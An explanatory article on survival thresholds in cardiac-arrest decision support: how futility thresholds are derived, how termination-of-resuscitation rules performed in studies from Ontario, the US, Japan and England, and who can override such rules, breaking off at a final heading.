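# Survival thresholds in resuscitation decision support, and who can override them

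## Survival estimates, thresholds and the decision to stop resuscitation

Resuscitation decision support is the use of rules, scores and statistical models to estimate whether a critically ill patient will survive and sometimes to advise staff to start, continue or stop treatment. The simplest tools are checklists short enough for an ambulance crew to remember. The newest are machine-learning models. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes work on using them to read heart rhythms, time shocks and forecast recovery. A tool that turns an estimate into advice needs a survival threshold, the estimated chance of survival below which it advises against treatment. It also needs someone to choose that threshold and someone with the authority to act against its advice.

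In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and without treatment the patient dies within minutes. Roughly 50 to 110 people in every 100,000 have one each year, according to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*. The treatment is cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which uses chest compressions, breaths, electric shocks and drugs to restart the heart. If the heart starts beating on its own again, the patient has return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), but is still far from recovered because the brain has gone without oxygen. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, report that nine in ten arrests kill immediately and that patients revived by CPR usually reach intensive care in a coma.

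### Three decisions

Doctors can decide in advance that nobody should attempt CPR if a patient's heart stops. They record this as a DNACPR order (do not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation; DNR in the United States), usually after weighing the burdens and poor odds of CPR against the length and quality of life it might bring. They make this decision without knowing what will cause the arrest or how quickly help will come.

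Stopping CPR that is already under way is a different decision, because the team knows a good deal about this particular arrest but has only minutes to decide. Termination-of-resuscitation (TOR) rules are meant for this decision. Each is a short list of criteria, and stopping is advised if the patient meets all of them.

After return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC), doctors and family may still decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, for example by turning off the ventilator. They often have days to decide, and the forecast is now mostly about how well the brain will recover. *Combination strategy for prognostication* reports that withdrawal after a poor forecast is the most common cause of death in post-resuscitation care.

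Without a tool, all three decisions rest on clinical judgement, which is uneven. *Doctors Are Inconsistent in Estimating Survival after CPR* reports that doctors' estimates are inconsistent, and that doctors also apply their own estimates inconsistently when they make DNACPR decisions. There is therefore a case for tools, even imperfect ones.

Some tools only display a probability, while others compare it with a threshold and give advice. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) write this extra step as a formula in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A model f takes a patient's characteristics x and returns a probability f(x), and the policy is to treat only if f(x) is above a threshold λ. When a tool shows only "4%", the doctor has to supply λ, but when it shows "stop", λ is built in. A doctor who disagrees with that advice may not be able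 to tell whether the disagreement is about the patient's chances or about how small a chance is worth taking. Patients and clinicians can reasonably hold different thresholds, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out, but a tool with a single built-in λ applies the same one to every patient.

(A bare number isn't harmless either. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, separate models that only assess risk from models that inform treatment, but they warn that a model can influence treatment indirectly too.)

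### Deriving the threshold

Take a patient who will certainly die without an attempt. Let p be the chance of survival with one. Let B be the value of a survival and H the harm of a failed attempt, both measured against dying with no attempt at all. The attempt brings an expected gain of pB and an expected loss of (1 − p)H. It is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{B + H}$$

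This is a version of the treatment threshold of Pauker and Kassirer, pioneers of medical decision analysis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H), for a doctor deciding whether to treat a disease that the patient may or may not have.

Anyone who adopts a threshold t has, by the same formula, implicitly set B/H at (1 − t)/t. A 1% threshold therefore implies that the benefit of a survival is 99 times the harm of a failed attempt. The ratio is 19 at 5% and 9 at 10%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* makes the same inference about a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

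Much of H, the harm of a failed attempt, may fall on people other than the patient, who is unconscious during cardiac arrest. *Adult “termination-of-resuscitation” (TOR)-criteria may not be suitable for children* mentions relatives who lose the chance to say goodbye. The International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the evidence behind resuscitation guidelines, lists the danger to ambulance crews who drive at speed with CPR in progress, and the pressure on hospitals. These harms are legitimate to count, but once H includes the needs of other patients, the threshold is partly a rationing rule. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, note that doctors sometimes tell patients a treatment is futile when the main reason for refusing it is expense.

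B isn't fixed either. The formula has two outcomes, success and failure, and a patient who survives permanently unconscious fits neither very well. Someone who regards that state as no better than death should count only the chance of a better recovery as p. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. When the threshold is this low, weighing H twice as heavily nearly doubles it, from 1% to just under 2%.

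### Where the 1% figure came from

The best-known threshold dates from 1990, when Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed a definition of medical futility, which means that a treatment has so little prospect of benefit that doctors need not offer it. By their numerical test, a treatment is futile if it has not worked in the last 100 cases. Clinicians and guideline writers have since turned this into a rule of thumb that treatment is futile if the chance of survival is below 1%.

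A run of 100 failures can occur even when the true survival rate is 1% or higher. If the true rate is 3%, the probability of seeing no survivors in 100 patients is 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, 100 failures in a row are still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, as Schneiderman himself acknowledged. If the true rate is exactly 1%, such a run occurs 37% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more at the same standard takes about 300 failures in a row. A doctor who stops after 100 failures may therefore believe that the ratio of B to H implied by the formula is 99, when the data allow a ratio as low as 32.

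Gabbay, Calvo-Broce and colleagues (2010) observe in *The Empirical Basis for Determinations of Medical Futility* that decisions to limit treatment in critically ill patients often rely on publications that claim futility from outcome data. If such a claim is based on only a few patients, zero survivors is weak evidence of futility.

Schneiderman defended the figure by arguing that giving CPR to everyone with a one-in-a-hundred chance puts 99 people through something painful and useless for the sake of one success. He did not claim that the line was free of values, and he allowed that doctors or society might prefer longer or shorter odds. But he only restated the ratio of 99 to 1 and did not show that it is the right one. If the alternative is certain death, plenty of people would accept 99 failed attempts on unconscious patients to save one life, but others would be appalled, particularly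 if the patient was frail and close to death anyway.

Truog, Brett and Frader (1992), whose article prompted the correspondence *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, went further and objected to the concept of futility itself. They wrote that its "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled" and that using it tends to hide the value choices in a decision to end treatment. Prince and colleagues likewise call thresholds of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% arbitrary. They add that machine learning can improve the estimate of p but cannot determine which p is too low. That seems right, because the ratio of B to H cannot be derived from outcome data, however much is collected.

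Surveys have not found a shared figure that a tool could adopt. Kadooka, Asai and Bito (2012), in *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, asked 401 physicians and 1,134 laypeople in Japan how low the likelihood of success would have to be for them to judge a treatment futile. Physicians' answers ranged from 0% to 80% and laypeople's from 0% to 95%. The median in both groups was 10%, ten times the conventional 1%. About 41% of the physicians and 34% of the laypeople named no threshold. Among those who did, 17% of laypeople and 7% of physicians wrote zero. The sample was not random (doctors passed questionnaires to colleagues, and the laypeople came from an internet panel), but sampling is unlikely to explain so wide a spread. "Success" also meant the desired physiological effect, which is a lower bar than survival.

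Clinicians have also used survival thresholds higher than 1%. According to *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments*, they have defined quantitative futility as an expected mortality of 90% or 95%, which corresponds to a survival threshold of 10% or 5%.

### Measuring the errors

Here, a flagged patient is one for whom the tool advises stopping or withholding treatment. A missed survivor is a flagged patient who survived, or would have survived with treatment. The rate of missed survivors can be expressed in two natural ways, which people often confuse.

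One is the share of survivors whom the tool flags. Specificity is the complement of this: the share of all survivors whom the tool correctly does not flag. If 100 patients survive and the tool flagged 2 of them, specificity is 98%. The other is the share of flagged patients who survive. If the tool flagged 400 patients and those same 2 survived, the figure is 0.5%. (In the research literature a "positive" result is usually a prediction of death. A missed survivor is then a false positive, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who die.)

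The survival rate of the whole population links the two. Call this rate s, the specificity Sp, and the share of deaths that the tool flags Se. Then:

$$\text{survival among flagged patients} = \frac{s(1-Sp)}{s(1-Sp) + (1-s)Se}$$

The top line counts flagged survivors, and the bottom line adds the flagged patients who die. Consider an invented rule that flags half of all deaths and has a specificity of 90%, so that it flags one survivor in ten. Applied to 1,000 patients, it gives these results:

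| Survival rate in the population | Survivors whom the rule flags | Deaths that the rule flags | Survival among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 10 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 2.2% |
| 25% | 25 of 250 | 375 of 750 | 6.3% |

The rule recognises survivors equally well in every row, yet it passes a 1% test in the first population and fails badly in the last. Where 2% of patients survive, a rule like this could flag about a quarter of all survivors before survival among flagged patients reached 1%, but where 25% survive, it could flag only about 1.5% of survivors. A place with low survival can therefore adopt a crude rule and still report that it meets the 1% threshold.

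ILCOR deals with this by applying the 1% standard to both quantities. Its reviewers look for a specificity and a positive predictive value of at least 99%, counting the margin of error. In the only study ILCOR found of a TOR rule in actual use, specificity was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval reached down to 92%, so the data could not exclude the possibility that the rule flags one survivor in twelve. The reviewers also ask ambulance services to test a rule on local data before using it, and to test it again as survival improves.

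A tool that produces probabilities is well calibrated if its predictions match observed rates, so that about 5% of the patients it gives a 5% chance of survival do survive. A threshold on a survival estimate means little without calibration. If patients given a 1% chance actually survive 4% of the time, a 1% threshold is really a threshold of about 4%. Good overall calibration can also hide differences in patients' chances. A flagged group with 1% survival might consist of 900 patients with no chance and 100 with a 10% chance.

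### Forecasts that bring about their own result

All of these measures assume that the observed outcome can show a forecast to be wrong, which it cannot do once staff have ended treatment because death was forecast.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would survive with full treatment. A rule for stopping treatment flags 100 patients, 5 of whom would survive if treated. Its true specificity is 95%, and true survival among flagged patients is 5%, far above a 1% threshold. Staff follow the rule and stop treatment on all 100 flagged patients, who all die. A researcher who later reviews the records finds 95 survivors, none of them flagged, and counts the five deaths the rule caused as correct predictions. The calculated specificity is therefore 100%, and survival among flagged patients is zero.

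A prediction that a patient will do badly can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional patient, Hans, who is 62 and comatose after a cardiac arrest. His tests point to severe brain damage, and his doctors and family agree to withdraw treatment. He dies whether or not the tests were right, so nobody finds out if they were wrong. Mertens and colleagues stress that even the deaths of patients who would have died anyway are not evidence that the test works, because researchers cannot separate them from the avoidable deaths. Doctors can discover that a forecast was too hopeful, because treatment continues and the patient does badly. Researchers who learn only from errors of this kind will drift towards advising doctors to stop too early. A new test can also inherit the old test's errors, since it will look accurate if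 it predicts the same deaths, even if use of the old test caused some of them.

Monitoring a model after its introduction may not catch this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a standard form of monitoring can fail. It tracks the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher survival estimate than a randomly chosen patient who died. In their simplified setting, patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups and doctors start to reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC stays level or rises. Where doctors previously treated everyone, the group with the worse forecast loses an effective treatment, which widens the survival gap between the groups. A higher AUC is then a sign of harm, in the sense of lower survival. Someone who accepts the threshold formula might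 think that avoiding failed attempts justifies some of that loss, but they would still want to know its size.

Calibration is more informative, up to a point. If a model gives flagged patients a 5% chance of survival and none of 100 survive, the gap between estimate and outcome is visible. But if the estimate is 1%, zero survivors in 100 is unsurprising, for the reason given above. Simple checklists give no probability to compare with the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in the same setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes, and so was useless for decisions.

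Retraining a model on the outcomes of decisions it influenced can make its estimates worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that allocates ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After engineers retrain the model on the new records, it gives the next such patient a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of these patients, but the records can't show this because none of them received it.

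In the threshold formula, p is the chance of survival if treatment continues, but hospital records show survival under whatever treatment patients actually received. If past teams gave up early on some kinds of patient, a model trained on their records will underestimate p for those patients. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate the outcome under a stated treatment, and trials that randomly assign whole hospitals to use a model or go without. The models require strong assumptions or trial data, and the trials are slow and expensive. Evidence can also come from places where law, religion or custom rules out withdrawing treatment. Continuing treatment just to test a forecast is ethically troubling, a concern Mertens and colleagues take seriously, because a patient correctly forecast to have severe brain damage may survive in exactly the state he or she would have wanted to avoid.

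In the study of a TOR rule in use, crews took 198 of 954 patients to hospital although the rule allowed them to stop resuscitation. ILCOR rightly records this as poor compliance, but these overrides also provide evidence about the rule, because a survivor it would have missed can be found only among such patients.

### Who can override a tool

An override is an authorised decision to act against the tool's advice. Few people can make one during CPR, because there is no time to consult anyone who isn't in the room or on the phone. The clinician leading the attempt can continue when the tool recommends stopping, or stop when it recommends continuing. A senior doctor may have to approve either course. ILCOR notes that in some countries only a doctor can legally end resuscitation. An ambulance crew there could not follow a stopping rule on its own authority.

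Patients can influence the decision mainly beforehand, by refusing CPR or by talking through a proposed DNACPR order. Afterwards they are usually unconscious, and most patients in intensive care have left no written instructions. Authority to speak for them then passes to a surrogate, generally a relative. Prince and colleagues cite research in which surrogates misjudged the patient's wishes in a third to a half of cases, which is a reason for caution about treating a surrogate's override as the patient's own. (It is not obviously a reason to prefer the tool, which may contain no information about the patient's wishes at all.)

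Ethics committees, independent boards and courts get involved when a dispute can wait, so they mostly deal with DNACPR orders and the withdrawal of life support. Jurisdictions differ over who has the final say. Prince and colleagues contrast Texas, where a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee may withdraw treatment judged futile, with Canada, where final authority rests with an independent board or the surrogate. Critics object that using an ethics committee may only pass the decision from one group of doctors to another.

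Prince and colleagues want doctors or courts to keep final responsibility when AI supplies the estimate. They concede that doctors may be tempted to defer to the estimate, and that a third opinion can complicate a dispute between a doctor and a family. If a crew overrides advice to stop CPR, someone at the hospital can still decide to stop, but once a crew stops against advice to continue, a senior doctor, surrogate or court can no longer reverse the decision.

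## Rules that tell ambulance crews when to stop

The basic life support rule is the stopping rule that researchers have tested most often on ambulance patients. It is meant for crews who can give CPR and use an automated defibrillator but can't give drugs or insert breathing tubes. It has three criteria: the crew did not see the patient's heart stop, nobody gave a shock, and the patient had no return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC). Under the rule, crews should continue resuscitation and drive to hospital unless all three criteria are met.

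Each criterion excludes a group of patients with better odds of survival. Someone who collapses in front of a crew gets CPR almost at once. An automated defibrillator delivers a shock only when it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct, so a patient who was never shocked probably never showed such a rhythm. No crew would abandon a patient whose heart is beating again.

The advanced life support rule is for crews who have drugs and airway equipment. It keeps the three criteria and adds two: no bystander saw the collapse, and no bystander gave CPR. A patient has to meet all five, so this rule flags fewer people for stopping resuscitation and should wrongly flag fewer who would have survived.

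Both rules have a threshold built in: the survival among flagged patients that researchers are willing to tolerate, mostly the conventional 1%.

### The Ontario validation

*Validation of a rule for termination of resuscitation in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Morrison, Visentin and colleagues, 2006) tested the basic rule on 1,240 adults in 24 ambulance systems in Ontario, Canada. Crews recorded whether each patient met the criteria but took everyone to hospital. This makes the study unusually informative, because patients who met the criteria still had a chance to survive.

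The rule flagged 776 patients, of whom 4 (0.5%) survived, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 0.9%. (Patient Care's *For Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest, Knowing When to Quit* (2006) misprints the survival rate as 0.05%.) Crews who followed the rule would have taken 37.4% of patients to hospital instead of all of them.

Only 41 people in the study survived, and the rule flagged 4 of them for stopping, nearly one in ten (a specificity of 90.2%). The rule therefore meets a 1% limit on the share of flagged patients who survived, but not on the share of survivors it flagged. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), a teaching appraisal of the study, describes the rule as missing only 0.5% of survivors, but that figure is the share of flagged patients who survived. The appraisal also notes that three of the four missed survivors had good brain function, so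 most people would not think their survival worse than death.

The study included only 1,240 of 1,620 eligible patients, and some sites enrolled as few as 21% of theirs. Morrison and colleagues argued that the missing patients were probably similar to those included, since survival was about the same at every site. They tested the rule in the same province where they had developed it, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rule would work elsewhere.

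The researchers also tested stricter versions of the rule. When they required a response time of more than eight minutes, survival among flagged patients fell to 0.3%, but crews would have had to take 68% of patients to hospital. When they required instead that no bystander had seen the collapse, survival fell to zero and crews would have had to take 62% to hospital. The researchers advised that stopping rules "should remain advisory" and that crews should weigh them against everything else they know about the patient.

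### The same rule in other places

Sasson, Hegg and colleagues (2008), in *Prehospital Termination of Resuscitation in Cases of Refractory Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, applied both rules to the records of 5,505 patients in eight US cities. Of the 2,592 patients who met the basic rule's criteria for stopping, 5 survived (0.2%). None of the 1,192 who met the advanced rule's criteria survived.

These figures look better than Ontario's, but crews in these cities were already stopping CPR at the scene on many patients. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that the advanced rule would have saved only 245 hospital trips, which implies that crews had already given up on the other 947 flagged patients. Those 947 deaths can't count in the rule's favour, for the reason that applies to any self-fulfilling prophecy. Zero survivors among the remaining 245 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.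 (Crews presumably took the more promising patients to hospital, so the rate across all 1,192 was probably lower than that.)

Detroit's results were much worse. *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit* (Husain, Chalek and colleagues, 2025) applied the basic rule to 656 arrests from before the city adopted it in June 2018. The rule flagged 444 patients for stopping, 13 of whom had survived (2.9%). Those 13 were about a third of the 38 survivors, and 4 of the 13 had good brain function. The abstract gives the specificity as 79%, but the body of the paper gives 65.8%, which matches the 25 of 38 survivors the rule did not flag.

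After Detroit adopted the rule, 0.9% of flagged patients survived (4 of 453) and specificity rose to 88.9%. Most of this improvement could be self-fulfilling, because crews took 77% of flagged patients to hospital before the change and only 34% afterwards. Among flagged patients taken to hospital, 3.8% survived before the change (13 of 342) and 2.6% after it (4 of 154), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

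Husain and colleagues conclude that the rule reduced transport without affecting survival, because overall survival fell only from 5.8% to 5.5%. They may be right, but the number of survivors fell from 13 to 4 among flagged patients and rose from 25 to 32 among unflagged patients. Some of those nine lives may have been lost because of the rule while something else improved survival among unflagged patients, but the numbers are too small to tell.

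Japan is a better place to test these rules because crews there may not stop CPR in the field unless the patient shows unmistakable signs of death, such as rigor mortis, so nearly everyone reaches a hospital. Suekane, Takayama and Morishita (2026), in *Reevaluating basic life support termination criteria using post-arrival data*, studied 59,114 adults whom crews took to 161 hospitals between 2014 and 2021. The basic rule would have flagged 43,737 of them. Of these, 408 (0.9%) were alive after 30 days, and 53 (about 1 in 825) had good brain function. These figures may be a little low, because hospital doctors might have stopped CPR early on patients who looked hopeless.

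| Place | Flagged by the basic rule | Survivors among flagged patients | Share of all survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 776 of 1,240 | 4 (0.5%) | 4 of 41 (10%) |
| Eight US cities | 2,592 of 5,505 | 5 (0.2%) | 5 of 392 (1%) |
| Detroit, before adoption | 444 of 656 | 13 (2.9%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Detroit, after adoption | 453 of 650 | 4 (0.9%) | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Japan | 43,737 of 59,114 | 408 (0.9%) | 408 of 3,567 (11%) |

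The basic rule's results in South Korea were close to those in Japan on one measure and worse on the other. In *Modification of termination of resuscitation rule with compression time interval*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) found that the rule flagged 11.7% of survivors and that 1.6% of flagged patients survived.

Differences in overall survival don't explain this spread. Overall survival was lower in Detroit than in the eight US cities, which should have made the rule look safer there, yet survival among flagged patients was more than ten times as high. The rule must be worse at recognising survivors in some places than in others, unless the difference comes from how many flagged patients crews in the eight cities never took to hospital.

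Timing could also matter, because a patient whose heart restarts after 20 minutes of CPR has "no ROSC" at minute 8 but not at minute 25. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, the rule's later "universal" version applies only after at least four two-minute rounds of CPR. Applying the rule too early is unlikely to be the problem in Detroit, though, under a protocol that has crews call a doctor about stopping only after 30 minutes.

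### Pooled evidence and rising survival

*Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Smyth, Gunson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 43 studies of 29 rules, covering about 1.1 million cases in 11 countries. None was a randomised trial, and only one followed crews using a rule. Smyth and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because several studies came from services that already stopped CPR in the field.

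The universal rule did best overall. It has the same three criteria as the basic rule and is called universal because crews with any level of training use it. It flagged 62% of the patients who died, but its pooled specificity was 88%, so it also flagged about one survivor in eight. The advanced rule had a specificity of 96% but flagged only about 27% of the patients who died.

Most of the studies came from places with very low survival. Smyth and colleagues therefore calculated what the rules would do where 8%, 10% or 12% of patients survive, holding each rule's accuracy constant. Per 1,000 resuscitation attempts, the results were as follows:

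| Rule | Overall survival | Patients flagged | Missed survivors | Survival among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 8% | 584 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Universal | 10% | 574 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Universal | 12% | 564 | 15 | 2.7% |
| Advanced | 8% | 239 | 3 | 1.3% |
| Advanced | 10% | 235 | 4 | 1.7% |
| Advanced | 12% | 231 | 5 | 2.2% |

Smyth and colleagues treat the universal rule as just acceptable at 8% survival, where its "miss rate" is 1.0%, and as over the limit at 10%, where the rate is 1.2%. They calculate the miss rate by dividing missed survivors by all resuscitation attempts, including the hundreds of patients who die whatever anyone does. This standard is much easier to meet than either of the two that ILCOR uses. The first is survival among flagged patients, which exceeds 1% for both rules in every row of the table. The second is the share of survivors flagged, which is 12%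 for the universal rule throughout. Smyth and colleagues also note that the European Resuscitation Council has argued that a success rate below 1% can still justify an attempt, in which case even the 1% limit is too lax.

England has roughly 34,000 resuscitation attempts and about 2,700 survivors a year. At that volume, a 1.0% miss rate means about 340 missed survivors annually. Smyth and colleagues calculate that there would be 68 more missed survivors if survival rose to 10%, and 170 more at 12%. No individual paramedic would notice, because one who attends three arrests a year would miss a survivor about once every 33 years.

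The assumption that the rule's accuracy stays constant is doubtful, and the error could go either way. If survival rises because more patients get an early shock, the extra survivors won't meet the criteria for stopping, and the rule will look better. If it rises because hospitals learn to save patients whose hearts never restarted in the field, the extra survivors will meet those criteria, and the rule will look worse.

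Continuing resuscitation also carries risks. Smyth and colleagues cite evidence that moving a patient during CPR reduces the chance of survival, and that ambulances crash more often than other vehicles of similar size. A rule that cut transport would reduce these risks. In England, however, the universal rule would change which patients go to hospital but hardly change the number. At 8% survival, it would send 41.6% of patients, and crews already take 41.7%.

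ILCOR nonetheless suggests in a draft recommendation that ambulance services may use stopping rules for adults, subject to local validation that takes account of "local culture, values, and setting" (Lauridsen, Allan and Greif, 2024, *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest termination of resuscitation (TOR) rules*). The recommendation is conditional and rests on very low-certainty evidence. One argument for it is that clinicians also stop too early, and a rule can prevent that by indicating that they should continue. The universal rule may recommend stopping for one survivor in eight, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for unaided judgement.

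ILCOR suggests not using the rules for children. In one study its reviewers list, 440 of the 1,097 children who survived (40%) had met the basic rule's criteria for stopping resuscitation. Of all the children who met those criteria, 7% survived.

### England looks for a rule and doesn't find one

Ambulance services in the UK use a national guideline that is more than 20 years old, rests on expert consensus and has never been formally evaluated. A publicly funded study called PROTECTeD set out to replace it. *Development of a national consensus guideline for termination of resuscitation* (Smyth, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tested 29 published rules on data from England's national cardiac arrest registry.

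English ambulance crews attempted resuscitation in over 34,400 cases in 2022 and stopped at the scene in 58% of them. The team excluded these 58%, because their deaths could not test a stopping rule. It also excluded patients who already had a heartbeat on the way to hospital. The remaining patients, about 16% of attempts, travelled with CPR still in progress.

Four rules recognised 99% of the survivors in this group, but they flagged fewer than 10% of cases for stopping resuscitation. Three others (one from the European Resuscitation Council, plus HAUKOOS1 and HAUKOOS3) flagged 45% to 55% of the survivors. The team concluded that existing rules would not help paramedics decide whom to transport.

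The paper is inconsistent about which rules did best. Its abstract lists three, Marsden, KOCARC 1 and GOTO1, while its results list four, GLOBBER1, GOTO1, KOCARC3 and Marsden. The results are the better guide, because only they state the criterion. Data from other studies support this. In the Korean figures that Lauridsen and colleagues tabulate, KoCARC 3 flagged fewer patients than KoCARC 1 (530 against 675) and slightly fewer survivors (6 against 7), as expected if the results list very cautious rules. In another study in their tables, Glober 1 flagged 290 of 4,041 patients and no survivors. The abstract may have ranked the rules by some overall measure that rewards flagging more deaths, so this isn't certain. The inconsistency matters little, because neither list contains a rule that the team thought useful.

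An earlier British study had more encouraging results. In *Reducing the futile transportation of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests*, House, Gray and McMeekin (2018) tested an even simpler rule on the patients one ambulance trust took to hospital over a year. The rule flags adults with a presumed cardiac cause, no shockable rhythm at the start and no ROSC at the scene. It flagged 832 patients, of whom 3 (0.4%) survived, and its specificity was 99.1%.

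The two results can be reconciled because the studies counted different patients. House and colleagues included everyone who went to hospital, even those with a heartbeat. Such patients provide many of the survivors, and a rule that requires "no ROSC" automatically classifies all of them correctly. PROTECTeD counted only patients about whom a crew might have been in doubt. This is a harder test, and more relevant to a paramedic deciding whether to leave for hospital.

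The safest rules flagged so few people partly because English crews had already stopped on most of the patients with the worst prospects. Smyth and colleagues' meta-analysis describes two further obstacles to using some of the rules in England. The Marsden, Goto 1 and advanced rules all require crews to continue if a bystander gave CPR, which now happens in nearly 70% of English arrests. Goto 1 also uses the patient's age, which would breach the Equality Act 2010.

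The rules rank differently on cost-effectiveness. In *Comparative cost-effectiveness of termination of resuscitation rules*, Khan, Petrou and colleagues (2024) found that the Korean rule KoCARC 2 cost £17,548 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), within the usual British limit of £20,000 to £30,000. The universal rule cost about £19.5 million per quality-adjusted life year. But in the Korean data KoCARC 2 flagged 11 of 120 survivors for termination, so a service that chose its rule by the British cost limit would accept far more missed survivors than a 99% specificity standard allows.

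After rejecting the rules, the PROTECTeD team wrote a guideline that relies on judgement. They surveyed ambulance services, interviewed clinicians and relatives, and took drafts to a conference where paramedics, doctors, professional bodies and members of the public voted on what to include. The new guideline lists factors for crews to consider and allows them to stop resuscitation whatever the heart's rhythm. Crews should then wait five minutes before formally recognising death. When the paper appeared in June 2026, national publication and roll-out were still pending.

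A weakness of this choice is that the modelling could not show how often crews stop too early. The team tested the rules on patients whom crews took to hospital, and found survivors on whom the rules would have stopped resuscitation. Nobody can test the crews' own decisions this way, because the 58% of patients on whom they stopped all died. Crews can take account of frailty, or of what a relative says the patient wanted, which a three-line rule can't. But their error rate is unknown, and the new guideline will do nothing to measure it.

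### Who can disregard the rule, and in which direction

In the one study of crews using a rule, the rule advised stopping for 586 patients, and the crews took 198 of them, a third, to hospital anyway. None of the 198 survived, according to Smyth and colleagues' meta-analysis. If the crews picked the patients they thought had a chance, this is fairly good evidence for the rule in that service, although zero survivors in 198 is still compatible with a true survival rate of about 1.5%.

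In Detroit, the power to override the rule rests largely with a doctor reached by phone or radio. Michigan requires a physician's permission before a crew can stop, and Husain and colleagues report that some physicians are uncomfortable giving it even when a patient clearly meets the criteria. This may partly explain why crews still took a third of the patients who met the criteria to hospital after the city adopted the rule.

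English paramedics described the opposite difficulty. Researchers on the PROTECTeD study interviewed 31 ambulance clinicians, who often felt confident that a patient would die or survive with a very poor quality of life, but believed the old guideline obliged them to continue resuscitation. Some also felt bound to continue when the patient was young, even after more than 30 minutes with no electrical activity in the heart and no CPR from bystanders. In the study's August 2026 synopsis, *Exploring and improving resuscitation decisions in out of hospital cardiac arrest*, Smyth, Brown and colleagues warn that this conflict between the guideline and the patient's best interests may cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's conscience.

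A survey of the ambulance services of England, Scotland and Wales found that a crew's authority to stop resuscitation depends on the patient's heart rhythm. All the services let registered clinicians stop when the heart shows no electrical activity. All but one also allow it in pulseless electrical activity, where the monitor shows an organised rhythm but the patient has no pulse, though most require the crew to get senior clinical advice first. For rhythms that a shock might correct, several services let doctors and specialist paramedics stop if advanced treatment has failed, while other paramedics normally have to call someone senior.

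The senior clinician advising a crew by phone doesn't necessarily have better evidence than the crew. In *How senior paramedics decide to cease resuscitation in pulseless electrical activity*, Coppola, Black and Endacott (2021) note that evidence-based guidance for this rhythm is limited and that crews typically rely on a senior clinician for support. That clinician may be a paramedic employed to work beyond the guidelines. One service had written its own checklist for these calls.

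Most of the 24 emergency department clinicians whom PROTECTeD interviewed thought that paramedics should have the power to stop resuscitation where appropriate, though some wanted senior hospital doctors to decide. The 14 bereaved relatives needed to know that the crew had done everything possible, and some found the length of the attempt distressing. They also said they could have told the crew what the patient would have wanted. The study interviewed no survivors, who have the most to lose from a stopping rule, because none of the three who made contact consented.

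In Japan, emergency department doctors decide when to stop resuscitation, rather than ambulance crews. *Termination-of-resuscitation rule for emergency department physicians treating out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients* (Goto, Maeda and Goto, 2013) therefore presents a rule for those doctors. Suekane and colleagues propose a blood test on arrival, because a high potassium level was the strongest predictor of death in their data. Among patients who met the basic rule and had a potassium level of at least 7.0 milliequivalents per litre, 27 of 12,800 (0.2%) were alive after 30 days, compared with 0.9% when the basic rule was used alone. Waiting for the test means that crews must take every patient to hospital, including the 99% of flagged patients who will die.

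## Rules for stopping resuscitation inside hospitals

A patient whose heart stops in hospital can get drugs, a defibrillator and a trained team within minutes. About 25% of these patients survive to leave hospital, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Researchers detail impact of CPR timing on likelihood of survival*. The figure is roughly 8% for people whom English ambulance crews try to resuscitate. As with ambulance rules, higher overall survival makes it harder to keep survival below 1% among the patients a stopping rule flags.

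Patients who receive CPR in hospital are also a selected group. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation* (Raffay, Wittig and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 3% to 8% of people who died in hospital received CPR. Doctors had already made a DNACPR decision for many of the others, so resuscitation teams see relatively few of the patients with the worst prospects.

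### UN10 in three datasets

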